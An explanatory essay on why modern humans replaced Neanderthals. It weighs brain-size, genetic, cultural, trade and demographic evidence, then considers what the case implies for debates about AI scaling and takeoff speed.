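# Why modern humans replaced Neanderthals, and what AI debates infer from it

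## Neanderthal brains and the argument built on them

Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and in western and central Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) had spread out of Africa into the same lands. Replacement, the usual word for this, means that Neanderthals ceased to exist as a separate population while modern humans spread, with some interbreeding between the two. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, or slightly larger, and an argument has grown up around that fact:

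1. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as modern human brains.
2. Brain size tracks intelligence.
3. Modern humans nevertheless replaced Neanderthals.
4. So something other than intelligence, or than the scale of the brain, decided the outcome.

Part of this reasoning is common in the study of human evolution. *Towards correlative archaeology of the human mind*, for example, infers from the similar brain sizes of Neanderthals and modern humans that a large brain alone does not set modern humans apart.

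The Neanderthal case interests writers on AI because AI developers have relied heavily on scaling, which means making a brain or an AI model more capable by enlarging it or, for AI, by training it with more data and computation. If large brains helped the Neanderthals so little, size may matter less than how a brain works or what knowledge its owner inherits. The case also comes up in disputes about how quickly and smoothly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called takeoff. Both disputes draw on a distinction between individual intelligence, which is what one mind can work out or learn without knowledge inherited from others, and cumulative culture, which is the knowledge and skill that build up over generations because people learn from one another.

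The two lessons joined by "or" in the conclusion depend on different assumptions about how intelligent Neanderthals were, so nobody can draw both at full strength. If Neanderthals were as intelligent as modern humans, a gap in intelligence did not decide the outcome, but the case gives no reason to doubt that larger brains are more intelligent. If they were less intelligent despite their large brains, then brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, and intelligence may have decided the outcome after all.

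### When and where the two populations met

The fossil that gave Neanderthals their name came from the Neander Valley, near Düsseldorf, in 1856. The anatomist Hermann Schaaffhausen described it a year later and placed it at a "low stage of development", according to ScienceAlert's *Brain scans reveal a surprise about Neanderthal intelligence*. Milne Publishing's textbook chapter *Part IV* lists Neanderthal sites well beyond western Europe, including in Croatia, Ukraine, Iraq, Israel and Uzbekistan.

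Estimates of when Neanderthals first appeared depend on which early fossils count as Neanderthal. Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* says they lived in Eurasia for more than 300,000 years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* says they were well established in Europe by about 175,000 years ago, and considerably earlier if a braincase from Swanscombe in England is Neanderthal.

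Modern humans reached the Levant long before their lasting spread into Europe, which came only within the last 50,000 years or so. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues, 2018) gives dates of 90,000 to 135,000 years ago for the modern human skulls from Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, and 50,000 to 70,000 years ago for a Neanderthal from Amud, also in Israel. The early modern humans in the region therefore did not put an end to Neanderthals, who lived there tens of thousands of years later.

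Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* estimates that interbreeding began roughly 50,500 years ago. Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago, so they and modern humans could have been in contact somewhere in Eurasia for some ten thousand years. The overlap in Europe was shorter, at 2,600 to 5,400 years according to Particle.news' *PNAS Study Finds Neanderthal Brains Fall Within Modern Human Range*. Neanderthal DNA now makes up about 1.7 percent of European genomes, 1.8 percent of Asian genomes and close to 0.5 percent of African genomes, according to research published in 2020 and reported by Smithsonian magazine.

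### Brain size, and size for a given body

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure the cavity that held them. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean of 1,415 millilitres for 25 adult Neanderthals, and a range of 1,172 to 1,740. Another compilation, in *Human Remains from the Pleistocene-Holocene Transition of Southwest China*, gives a Neanderthal mean of 1,407 millilitres, with a standard deviation of 172. For early modern humans, it lists 1,450 for a skull from Herto in Ethiopia and an average of 1,556 for Skhul and Qafzeh. Neanderthals did have bigger brains than people alive today, as is often said, but not bigger than these early members of our own species.

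The cavity also contains fluid and membranes. Kochiyama and colleagues estimated the brain tissue alone, for four Neanderthals, four early modern humans and 1,185 living people:

| Group | Cerebrum (cc) | Cerebellum (cc) | Cerebellum divided by cerebrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals (4) | 1,161 ± 177 | 149 ± 33 | 0.127 |
| Early modern humans (4) | 1,135 ± 83 | 153 ± 9 | 0.135 |
| Living people (1,185) | 1,097 ± 115 | 149 ± 15 | 0.136 |

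The cerebrum is the large folded upper part of the brain, and the cerebellum is the smaller structure beneath it at the back. Their combined volume is about 1,310 cc in the Neanderthals and 5 percent less, 1,246 cc, in living people. The team found no statistically significant difference in total volume. Individuals varied far more. The Neanderthal from Amud had a brain volume of nearly 1,490 cc, while the one from Forbes' Quarry in Gibraltar had barely 1,020 cc.

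Larger bodies usually go with larger brains, and Neanderthals were heavily built. Biologists often correct for body size with the encephalization quotient, which the psychologist Harry Jerison devised. It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass typical of a mammal of its weight, which Jerison put at 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. Under that formula, a body 8 percent heavier accounts for a brain 5 percent larger, and the whole Neanderthal advantage over living people disappears. The NESS (2022), the blog of the New England Skeptical Society, likewise describes Neanderthal brains as bigger only in proportion to their bodies.

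The correction may not help. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* reports that in some comparisons of primates on problem-solving tests, absolute brain size predicted performance and relative size did not. If absolute size matters, the uncorrected figures are the right ones. But the same review cites work in which small-brained lemurs did as well as larger-brained primates on many physical and social tasks. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form, that the two populations had brains of about the same size. The second premise is a rough tendency across species whose brains differ several-fold in size, and it is of little use for ranking two populations whose averages differ by a few percent.

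### What a skull shows about the brain it held

Neanderthal and modern human brains might differ in arrangement even if they do not differ in size. The evidence comes from endocasts, physical or digital casts of the inside of a skull, which preserve the brain's overall shape and faint impressions of its surface. Neanderthal endocasts are longer and lower than the rounded endocasts of modern humans. Ralph Holloway of Columbia University, who studies fossil brains, says in Scientific American's *Reading Neandertal Minds* that Neanderthal brains were a little flatter than ours but just as big, with almost identical frontal lobes, the region most involved in solving problems. Neanderthals also shared with modern humans at least one trait of brain organisation that other primates lack. It concerns how the different parts of the brain evolved, and the researchers who identified it in 2023 describe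 it in Live Science's *Human and Neanderthal brains have a surprising 'youthful' quality in common*.

In 2013 Eiluned Pearce and colleagues proposed that Neanderthal and modern human brains were similar in total size but organised differently. Neanderthals had larger eye sockets, from which the team inferred larger eyes and larger visual areas at the back of the brain. Their heavier bodies would also have needed more brain tissue to control them. In a brain of the same size, that would leave less tissue for other tasks, especially keeping track of social relationships. A critic replied in a National Geographic post that brains are highly plastic and that people with brain injuries often recover a behaviour through another neural route, so a different layout need not mean a missing ability. The critic also brought up Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who had inferred women's supposed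 inferiority from the backs of their heads.

Kochiyama and colleagues went further and tried to estimate the volumes of separate brain regions. They made digital endocasts from CT scans of the eight fossil skulls, and used MRI scans of living people to build an average brain inside an average endocast. They then computed how to deform the average endocast to match each fossil one, and applied the same deformation to the brain inside. Because the brain's regions were labelled, this gave volumes for 13 regions in each fossil. To check the method, they warped chimpanzee brains into the shape of bonobo brains, and the reverse, and judged the results good enough.

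The clearest difference was in the cerebellum, which was smaller relative to the rest of the brain in Neanderthals than in early or living modern humans. The visual region at the back of the cerebrum was larger in Neanderthals than in early modern humans, in line with the 2013 proposal. The frontal regions did not differ. The parietal region, towards the top and back of the head, was larger in living people than in Neanderthals, but it did not differ between Neanderthals and early modern humans, so it cannot explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals.

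The team used test scores from more than a thousand living people to connect the cerebellum with cognitive ability. People with larger cerebellums for their brain size did slightly better on attention and inhibition, language, working memory and episodic memory, but not on processing speed. The team suggested from this that Neanderthals were less able to adapt and innovate, and that this difference may have driven their replacement.

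The associations are real but very weak. The statistics that Kochiyama and colleagues report correspond to correlations of about 0.09 to 0.13, and even at the top of that range the cerebellum accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in scores. The fossil evidence comes from only four Neanderthals. The team also found that the right half of their cerebellum was smaller than the left and linked this to language, but warned that damage to the bones after burial could produce the same asymmetry. The timing is also a problem for the argument, because the people of Skhul and Qafzeh already had the larger cerebellum, and Neanderthals lived on for another 50,000 years or more.

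The method is also biased. It starts with a living human brain and changes it only as much as needed to match the skull's inner surface. The reconstruction will therefore miss any Neanderthal peculiarity that didn't affect that surface, such as a shifted boundary between two regions or a different pattern of connections.

### The 2026 comparison with living populations

Kochiyama and colleagues had no standard for judging how large a regional difference must be to matter. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) provided one by applying deformation mapping to MRI scans of two groups of living people, one from the United States and one from China, and comparing the average volumes of the same 13 regions. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* reports samples of 100 Americans of European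 ancestry and 100 Han Chinese, while GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* reports 200 people in the group of European descent.

In 9 of the 13 regions, the two living groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals did from the modern humans of their time. Schoenemann and colleagues argue that anyone who considers the Neanderthal differences important for cognition and evolution must say the same of the differences among living populations. Hardly any researcher accepts that about living people, so the same kind of evidence should not count against Neanderthals.

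They also translated the fossil differences into expected differences in cognition, and found effects of 0.14 standard deviations or less. A standard deviation measures the spread of scores within a population. On an IQ scale it is 15 points, so 0.14 standard deviations is about two points. If scores follow a bell curve in both populations, a random member of the higher-scoring population would outscore a random member of the other 54% of the time with a difference of that size, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

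The figure is small because anatomy correlates only weakly with test scores. An estimate of this kind multiplies the anatomical gap between two groups, in standard deviations, by that correlation. In the 2018 data, the four Neanderthals' ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum was 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations below the modern human averages, based on the spread among living people. Multiplying this gap by a correlation of 0.13 gives a rough estimate of a little over 0.2 standard deviations, or about three IQ points. That is somewhat above the published ceiling, and it relies on a less precise measure of the cerebellum, but it is still a small difference.

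If regional volumes explain so little of the cognitive variation among living people, nearly all of it must come from things that volumes miss, such as brain wiring, brain chemistry and upbringing. Two populations could differ in some of these without any visible difference in their skulls. The 0.14 is therefore an upper limit only on the gap that the measured anatomy implies, and the true gap could have been larger or could have favoured Neanderthals. Living people can take cognitive tests, but there is no comparable evidence for Neanderthals, so the parity argument removes a reason for thinking them less able without showing that they were equally able.

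Counting regions is a limited method because it gives each one the same weight. Live Science reports that one of the largest Neanderthal differences was correlated with attention and inhibition. In the 2018 data, that ability had the strongest link to the cerebellum. Someone who thinks the cerebellum was decisive will give the other regions little weight. Schoenemann calls deformation mapping "possibly the best we'll get" short of finding a preserved Neanderthal brain, and he told Scientific American that the results are provisional. His team compared only two living populations and notes that a wider survey might find even larger differences.

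In response to the new paper, Naomichi Ogihara, a co-author of the 2018 reconstruction, agrees with Schoenemann that genetic swamping, the absorption of a small population into a larger one through interbreeding, played a part. But he thinks a full explanation must include some gap in intelligence, however tiny, because a small average difference could matter "over many generations", he told Scientific American. Schoenemann and colleagues think the two populations overlapped too briefly for such a difference to matter.

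A slight reproductive advantage could have had a large effect during the 2,600 to 5,400 years, or roughly 100 to 200 generations, that modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped. If modern humans had raised just 1 percent more surviving children per generation, their numbers relative to Neanderthals would have grown about threefold in 100 generations and sevenfold in 200. But Ogihara lacks evidence that a difference of two or three IQ points existed, or that it would have produced even a 1 percent advantage.

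An older paper, *The false dichotomy* (2016), defends a cognitive difference on other grounds. It argues that researchers who call Neanderthals indistinguishable from modern humans have to ignore the differences between the skulls, and do so because they confuse "different" with "inferior". The two populations could have thought differently in ways that natural selection acted on, without either being more intelligent in general. The parity argument weakens the appeal to skulls but not the distinction between "different" and "inferior". A difference in kind would be as much of a problem for the second premise as a difference in degree, since no single scale of intelligence could measure it.

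### Genetic evidence

Geneticists can study Neanderthal brains without fossil skulls, because many living people carry Neanderthal gene variants and laboratories can insert others into human cells. Some of the results point to differences in how the brain develops. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018) explains that research into why modern human skulls are so round led to two genes, one involved in the birth of neurons and the other in the insulation of nerve fibres. The institute's researchers see no reason to expect a straightforward link between overall brain shape and behaviour. Living people with more Neanderthal DNA tend to have a deeper groove and more tissue in one part of the right parietal lobe, according to BioTechniques' *Neanderthal footprints in the modern human brain*. Knowable Magazine's *New finds about Neanderthal brains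 and behavior* describes an experiment in which human brain cells with a Neanderthal version of a developmental gene grew into tiny popcorn-shaped structures, while cells with the modern version formed smoother spheres.

At least one attempt to draw conclusions about cognition from such findings has held up poorly. Pinson and colleagues had proposed, from laboratory experiments, that a change of one amino acid in the gene *TKTL1* was a major cause of the difference between modern human and Neanderthal brains. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* tested this in 62 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, who carry the archaic version. Sixteen of them were men, who have only one copy of the gene and therefore no modern version to compensate. The archaic variant made little difference to the frontal lobes or to overall cognition, which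 is strong evidence against a dramatic effect. However, with 62 carriers, chance alone shifts an average by about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the study could not detect an effect as small as the one Schoenemann and colleagues calculated.

A team under Jacob Michaelson at University of Iowa Health Care reported in April 2026 that Neanderthals and modern humans shared genomic innovations for complex language. This counts against the older idea that Neanderthals lacked the biological basis for such language, though shared genes do not show how they spoke.

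A finding from November 2026 illustrates how loosely a single gene, brain anatomy and ability can be linked. Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the Neanderthal genome, identified a Neanderthal variant near the gene *DAAM1* that is associated with a smaller occipital lobe, the visual region at the back of the brain. National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026) reports that each copy reduces the lobe by about 0.85 cc and that carriers showed no loss of intelligence. The reduction is under 1 percent of the lobe per copy, so it cannot show that larger changes would also be harmless. Oddly, Neanderthals themselves had larger occipital lobes than modern humans. Pääbo's explanation is that many genes shape the brain, and one variant can have the opposite effect to the rest combined. A variant's effect on cognition can likewise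 differ from that of the whole genome. Living carriers have at most about 2 percent of a Neanderthal genome, and nobody has measured how the full genome affected cognition.

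## How culture, trade and numbers could decide the outcome

Skulls and genes do not settle how individual Neanderthals and modern humans compared in intelligence, so several researchers have asked whether one population could replace the other if the two were equally intelligent. In their mathematical models, the surviving population has more knowledge passed down from earlier generations, a better way of dividing work, more children or more people.

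Most of these models involve competitive exclusion, in which one population eliminates another that competes for the same limited resources. This requires Neanderthals and modern humans to have lived in much the same way. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined archaeological sites and dates with climate simulations and found that the two populations exploited similar niches.

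### Culture and the collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the term collective brain for a population whose members produce and keep know-how by learning from one another. Most learners end up a little worse than the expert they imitate, so a skill decays unless someone occasionally improves on it. In a large population, more people try, so it is more likely that someone will do better than the expert and that others can copy the improvement. Skills can decay faster than people improve them when a population is small or scattered, and a difficult technique can disappear even though nobody has become less intelligent.

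Larissa Straffon and Claudio Tennie apply similar reasoning to art in Cambridge Core's *Rethinking Neanderthal Art* (2025). Neanderthals used pigments and made ornaments and engravings, as early modern humans did, but they lived in small, scattered groups. Straffon and Tennie think such groups had little need to mark their identity or maintain a shared style, so their art did not build up into a tradition.

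In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki put the link between culture and population into a standard model of competing species. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, restate the model and extend it to populations spreading across a landscape. Its competition equations are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + b₁₂N₂) / M₁]

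dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + b₂₁N₁) / M₂]

N₁ is the number of Neanderthals in an area and N₂ the number of modern humans. Each r is a population's growth rate when it has plenty of room, and each M is its carrying capacity, the number of people the area can support. The coefficient b₁₂ is how much one extra modern human slows Neanderthal growth, relative to one extra Neanderthal. At 0 the two populations do not compete, and at 1 they compete with each other as much as among themselves.

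M is fixed in the standard model, but here it rises with culture, which depends on population size. The 2016 version uses a culture level, such as the size of a toolkit, that rises faster in larger populations because they innovate more. The 2018 version counts the people who have a useful skill, and M jumps from a low to a high value once enough people have it. A larger population then has more skilled people, who get more food, which allows the population to grow further. A population on its own can settle in either of two stable states, small with little culture or large with a lot, depending on its history.

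Suppose an area supports 100 people with the low culture and 300 with the high one, a population needs at least 150 people to keep the high culture, and both competition coefficients are 0.5. If modern humans number 300, they put as much pressure on Neanderthals as 150 extra Neanderthals would. The area can feed only 100 Neanderthals, so they die out. With coefficients of 0.2, the pressure equals that of about 58 extra Neanderthals, and about 42 survive. In general, Neanderthals with the low culture die out if the coefficient exceeds the low carrying capacity divided by the high one, which is one third in this example.

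A small incoming group has a harder task, because it may be too small to maintain its own culture. If the newcomers in the example lost their skills before they numbered 150, the two populations would settle at about 67 people each. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki found that a small group could nevertheless displace a larger one if it arrived with a big enough cultural advantage. According to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, the minimum size of the group falls in three circumstances:

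- The newcomers' cultural advantage is larger.
- Culture changes slowly compared with population growth, which gives the newcomers time to multiply before their skills fade.
- A cultural lead also makes the newcomers stronger competitors, which increases the lead further.

In the 2018 model, modern humans can expand in two waves. The first wave is sparse and has few skilled people, so archaeologists might easily miss it. A second wave, driven by the cultural difference, can follow and may replace the Neanderthals.

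All of this can happen when the two populations have identical learning abilities and birth rates, but the difference in culture is then a starting condition that the model does not explain. The equations also work with a difference in intelligence. A population that forgets skills less often, or reinvents them more often, has a larger share of skilled members and needs fewer people to reach the high state. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki considered this possibility, too. Their result shows that replacement is possible with equal intelligence, but gives no reason to favor that explanation over one in which intelligence differed.

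The evidence for a link between population size and culture is mixed. Overcoming Bias' *Growth Mode Jump Example* quotes genetic estimates that population densities in Europe in the early Upper Palaeolithic, when modern humans were settling there, were similar to those in sub-Saharan Africa when modern behaviour first appeared. But Wakano and colleagues acknowledge that among recent hunter-gatherers, population size does not correlate with the number of tool types. Aoki responds that all the groups surveyed may be near the same stable state, in which case small differences in size would not matter much. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

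Researchers also dispute the size of the cultural gap. Wakano and colleagues write that the archaeological record no longer supports a simple contrast between Neanderthal and modern human cultures. Some of the archaeologists they cite see no substantial difference in technology and think modern humans were simply more numerous.

### Trade and the division of labour

*How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) proposed that modern humans replaced Neanderthals because they specialised and traded. The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005) describes the steps. The best hunters among modern humans hunt full time, while poor hunters make clothes and tools. They trade with each other, so everyone in the group gets more meat and more children are born. Because game is limited, Neanderthals get less of it and their numbers fall.

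The extra meat comes from specialization. Suppose a good hunter can bring in 10 kilograms a day and a poor one 2, they are equally good at making tools, and each spends half their time hunting and half making tools. Together they bring in an average of 6 kilograms a day. If the good hunter only hunts and the poor one makes tools for both, they get 10 kilograms and just as many tools, without either becoming more intelligent or skilful.

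Chu (2022) explains in *Natural selection and Neanderthal extinction in a Malthusian economy* that, without trade, the biologically less efficient population dies out in this model. Trade can reverse this result. Shogren gave Neanderthals an advantage by assuming that they were better hunters, according to a New Scientist report reproduced in History News Network's *Did Free Trade Kill Off the Neanderthals?* (2005). Neanderthals still died out within 7,000 years in two of three simulations, and they coexisted with modern humans in the third.

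The Economist says extinction takes between 2,500 and 30,000 years, depending on the numbers fed into the model, and that this fits the roughly 10,000 years of overlap then accepted. But a range that wide would fit almost any estimate of the overlap. More recent estimates put the overlap in Europe at only 2,600 to 5,400 years. If they are right, any runs of the model that took longer are wrong.

The palaeoanthropologist Eric Delson objected in the New Scientist report that much of the evidence for trade came from the Gravettians, a modern human culture that he dated to 28,000 years ago at the earliest, while the last Neanderthals had died about 29,000 years ago. Later research dates the end of the Neanderthals to about 40,000 years ago, still well before the Gravettians. The objection does not refute the whole argument about trade, because Shogren also pointed to long-range imports by the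 earlier Aurignacians, according to Newswise.

Delson also objected that the model treats meat as the only food. If Neanderthals could eat plants instead, the loss of game would have reduced their births less than the model implies.

The archaeological evidence for trade is mostly objects found far from their source. The Economist mentions tools of non-local stone and seashell jewellery found far inland, and History News Network adds ivory and fossils. A shell found inland may have passed from group to group, but one person may also have carried it all the way. Modern human dwellings had separate areas for different uses, which suggests specialised work.

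For Neanderthals, the argument relies on a lack of such finds. In the Newswise release, Shogren says that the evidence does not support trade within or between Neanderthal groups. Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2008) are more cautious in *Coevolution of human speech and trade*, writing that Neanderthals probably did not trade to the same extent as modern humans. A writer at Econlib complained that the 2005 paper had a lot of superfluous mathematics for the amount of convincing evidence.

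Salon's *The paleoeconomic case for free trade* (2006) pointed out that the theory also did not explain why modern humans traded in the first place. The 2008 paper offers an answer. In its model, someone who works alone produces and eats an amount Y. A specialist who finds a willing partner gets Y + Z − T, where Z is the gain from trade and T is the amount lost in finding a partner and reaching a deal. A specialist who meets someone unwilling to trade is left with κY − T, where κ is a fraction below 1 because a specialist's own output makes a poor diet.

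If a share σ of the population is willing to trade, specialising pays on average when

σ(Y + Z − T) + (1 − σ)(κY − T) > Y

Solving for σ gives

σ > [Y(1 − κ) + T] / [Y(1 − κ) + Z]

With Y = 1, κ = 0.8 and Z = 0.5, the threshold is 0.43 when T is 0.1 and 0.86 when T is 0.4. Above the threshold, each new trader makes trading more attractive to others, until everyone trades. Below it, traders lose out and stop trading. If T exceeds Z, trading is never worthwhile.

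People in sparse populations have to search longer for a trading partner, which makes trade harder. Two equally intelligent populations could therefore end up with different economies because one was sparser. If so, trade depends partly on numbers and cannot be a wholly separate explanation for why modern humans replaced Neanderthals.

Horan and colleagues add that better speech would have lowered T. They draw on the view that Neanderthals lacked a modern vocal tract, which they admit was unsettled. Recent evidence of shared genomic innovations for language weakens that part of their case, but the threshold argument does not depend on it.

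Bower's *Stone Age Role Revolution* reports that the archaeologists Steven Kuhn and Mary Stiner also trace specialisation to geography. In the resource-rich tropics where modern humans evolved, it became advantageous for men to hunt while women and children gathered plants and other foods. Neanderthals evolved where large animals were the main resource and did not develop this division of labour.

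### Births and population size

In the economist Angus Chu's model, a population can win without trade or better technology. People with more food have more children, but a larger population leaves less land for each person, so growth eventually stops. How fast a population can grow on given land depends on its hunting productivity multiplied by the labour people put in and their preference for having children, divided by the resources needed to raise them.

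Because these factors multiply, high fertility can outweigh poor hunting. If Neanderthals were 20 percent more productive hunters but modern humans had a 26 percent advantage on the fertility side, modern humans would have a 5 percent overall advantage (1.26 / 1.20 = 1.05). They would also eat less per person than Neanderthals, which Chu thinks their slighter build may reflect.

The outcome depends on how strongly population size affects each group's share of the land. Under full competition, a population with twice as many people gets twice as much land. The ratio between the populations then changes by the same factor in every generation, and the less fertile one dies out. To go from one modern human for every ten Neanderthals to a hundred for every one, the ratio has to grow a thousandfold:

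| Advantage per generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 142 |
| 1 percent | about 694 |

Modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for roughly 100 to 200 generations. An advantage of 5 percent would have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals in that time, while an advantage of 1 percent would have left modern humans in the minority. The required advantage is between 3.5 and 7 percent, which is small by everyday standards but well above the 1 percent that archaeologists might fail to notice.

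If land is less sensitive to population size than it is under full competition, both populations survive indefinitely in the equations. Chu's formula raises the advantage to a power that grows as competition becomes more intense. With plausible-looking mid-range values, a 5 percent advantage yields only about 1.2 modern humans per Neanderthal. Just short of full competition, the same advantage can yield more than 10,000 per Neanderthal. A real population so badly outnumbered would be unlikely to last, so extinction in practice requires very intense competition, but not the full competition that the equations require.

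Chu cites work by Erik Trinkaus that found similar mortality in the two populations but lower fertility in Neanderthals. This is some evidence for Chu's model over the older one in Flores's *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, in which Neanderthals die out over 5,000 to 10,000 years because of higher mortality. But Chu also shows that his equations can accommodate disease, hunting dogs, a lack of specialisation or a shortage of large prey, each as a change in one of the factors. Greater intelligence could be included in the same way, as higher hunting productivity.

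Other researchers explain the replacement without assuming that modern humans had any advantage over Neanderthals. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, the two populations compete on equal terms, and random changes in their numbers eventually eliminate one of them. Without migration, a population that starts as one eleventh of the total has a one in eleven chance of surviving. Continued migration out of Africa raises modern humans' odds, because new arrivals can replace those who die out locally, while Neanderthals have no outside population to replace their losses.

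Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, leave out competition with modern humans altogether. They start from the evidence that Neanderthal populations were already small, and add inbreeding, random fluctuations and Allee effects, the difficulties individuals have in surviving or finding mates when few others are around. They find that these factors might have been enough to end the Neanderthals even if they had been identical to modern humans in cognition and culture.

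### Interbreeding and isolation

Neanderthals may also have disappeared partly through genetic swamping, which does not require either population to be more intelligent or more fertile. In a computer simulation of 1,500 generations, described in ASU News' *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* (2011), the more numerous modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding.

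Simple blending does not easily explain how little Neanderthal DNA survives. Discover's *Non-zero sum transitions in the human past* reports a study that found a tenfold increase in population in western Europe at the transition. If modern humans had outnumbered Neanderthals ten to one and mixed freely with them, and all had left equal numbers of descendants, about 9 percent of the resulting DNA would be Neanderthal. Europeans today have less than 2 percent. Natural selection may have removed some of it, but most Neanderthals may also have left no descendants among modern humans.

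Models of the expansion support the same conclusion. Wakano and colleagues describe simulations by Mathias Currat and Laurent Excoffier in which even a little interbreeding at the advancing edge of the modern human population brings in far more Neanderthal DNA than people now carry, so Currat and Excoffier concluded that something must have limited interbreeding. Swamping may have contributed to the replacement, as Schoenemann and Ogihara both believe, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

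Chu (2025), in *A Malthusian model of hybridization in human evolution*, adds a third population, of mixed descent, to his model. If its members are fertile enough, or interbreeding is common enough, this population replaces both original ones. Early modern humans would then have disappeared as a separate population too.

David Reich, a geneticist at Harvard, has suggested that swamping also happened at the beginning of Neanderthal history. He sketched the idea on a whiteboard after a 2026 interview, and Dwarkesh summarises it in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. In this account, a small population near the Caucasus developed Middle Stone Age technology about 300,000 years ago and spread. Some entered Europe and mixed with the archaic humans there, who swamped them genetically. The descendants of this mixed population became the Neanderthals. Others entered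 Africa, mixed with different archaic humans and became our ancestors.

The model, which Dwarkesh calls "heretical", differs from the standard account, in which Neanderthals were a separate archaic lineage. If Reich is right, Neanderthals and modern humans inherited the same culture, so Neanderthals did not start out behind. Their cultures could still have diverged over the next 250,000 years, especially if one population was smaller or less connected.

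Climate could have broken up those connections. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that the Neanderthal population shrank even though the territory suitable for them stayed stable or grew. One possible explanation is that scattered groups were confined to worsening areas, such as Iberia, and could not reach better land in central Europe. They would also have exchanged fewer migrants and so lost genetic variety. On Henrich's account, isolation would have harmed them further by leaving each group with fewer people to learn from.

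### What the models can establish

A model can show that a cause would have been enough to make Neanderthals disappear under certain starting conditions, but not that those conditions existed or that the cause operated. Extinction can result from a cultural advantage in the model by Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, from trade in the one by Horan and colleagues, and from small population size alone in the one by Vaesen and colleagues. Because all three models can produce an extinction, the fact that Neanderthals died out does little to show which one is right.

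Climate scientists at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science ran supercomputer simulations and concluded that only competition, not abrupt climate change or interbreeding, could explain how quickly Neanderthals vanished, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*. But the simulations could rule out those alternatives only as the researchers modelled them, and specialists have not agreed that competition was the cause. In a survey of 216 palaeoarchaeologists, reported in Discover's *A Leading Theory Behind Neanderthal Extinction May Surprise You*, demography was the leading explanation, followed by the environment and then competition.

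Better tests would use traces that one cause leaves and another does not. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) examines whether replacement through an advantage and replacement by chance would leave different patterns in the record. Population size before contact is another possible test. If small numbers alone caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, they should have been in difficulty before modern humans arrived. But Wakano and colleagues cite evidence that, in Germany at least, Neanderthals may have been most numerous just before then.

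## What the case says about scaling from chimpanzees to humans

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet humans have reached the Moon while chimpanzees make only simple tools. Some writers on AI infer that a modest increase in scale can bring a very large increase in ability. AI developers have increased the computation used to train leading models several-fold a year, so a threefold increase is small by their standards. If AI models respond to scale as primate brains seem to have done, takeoff could be abrupt.

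Critics of this inference note that Neanderthals also had large brains, and conclude that cumulative culture explains the success of modern humans better than brain size does. If they are right, comparing humans with chimpanzees leads people to credit larger brains with achievements that came from inherited knowledge.

### A 5 percent difference and a threefold one

This objection is weak because Neanderthals and modern humans differed so little in brain size. Neanderthal brains were about 5 percent larger than those of living people, whereas tripling a brain's size takes more than 22 successive increases of 5 percent.

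Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, and warns that childhood nutrition and other factors may explain part of it. Among living people, one standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent. By a rough calculation, a brain 10 percent larger therefore goes with an IQ about 4.5 points higher (0.3 × 15), and the Neanderthals' 5 percent advantage in brain size would correspond to about two points. Archaeologists could not detect such a difference, and any small disadvantage elsewhere would cancel it. If the same relationship held up to a threefold difference in brain size, like that between chimpanzees and humans, the gap would be about 50 points. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it shows that a weak link between brain size and ability is compatible with a negligible effect between Neanderthals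 and modern humans and a large one between chimpanzees and humans.

Neanderthals were also far closer to modern humans than to chimpanzees in what they could do, as their ornaments and engravings show. That fits the scaling argument but adds little support, because Neanderthals and modern humans may both have inherited large brains and culture from their common ancestor. For the same reason, researchers cannot separate the effect of brain size from that of culture by comparing the two. They would need a population with large brains and no culture, or one with small brains and a rich culture.

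### Returns to larger brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, estimates that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. But he thinks most of the difference in ability is "algorithmic", meaning that it lies in how the brain processes information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

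Yudkowsky does think that larger brains gave human ancestors a reproductive advantage. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking brought no extra surviving children, selection would favour a smaller brain to save energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

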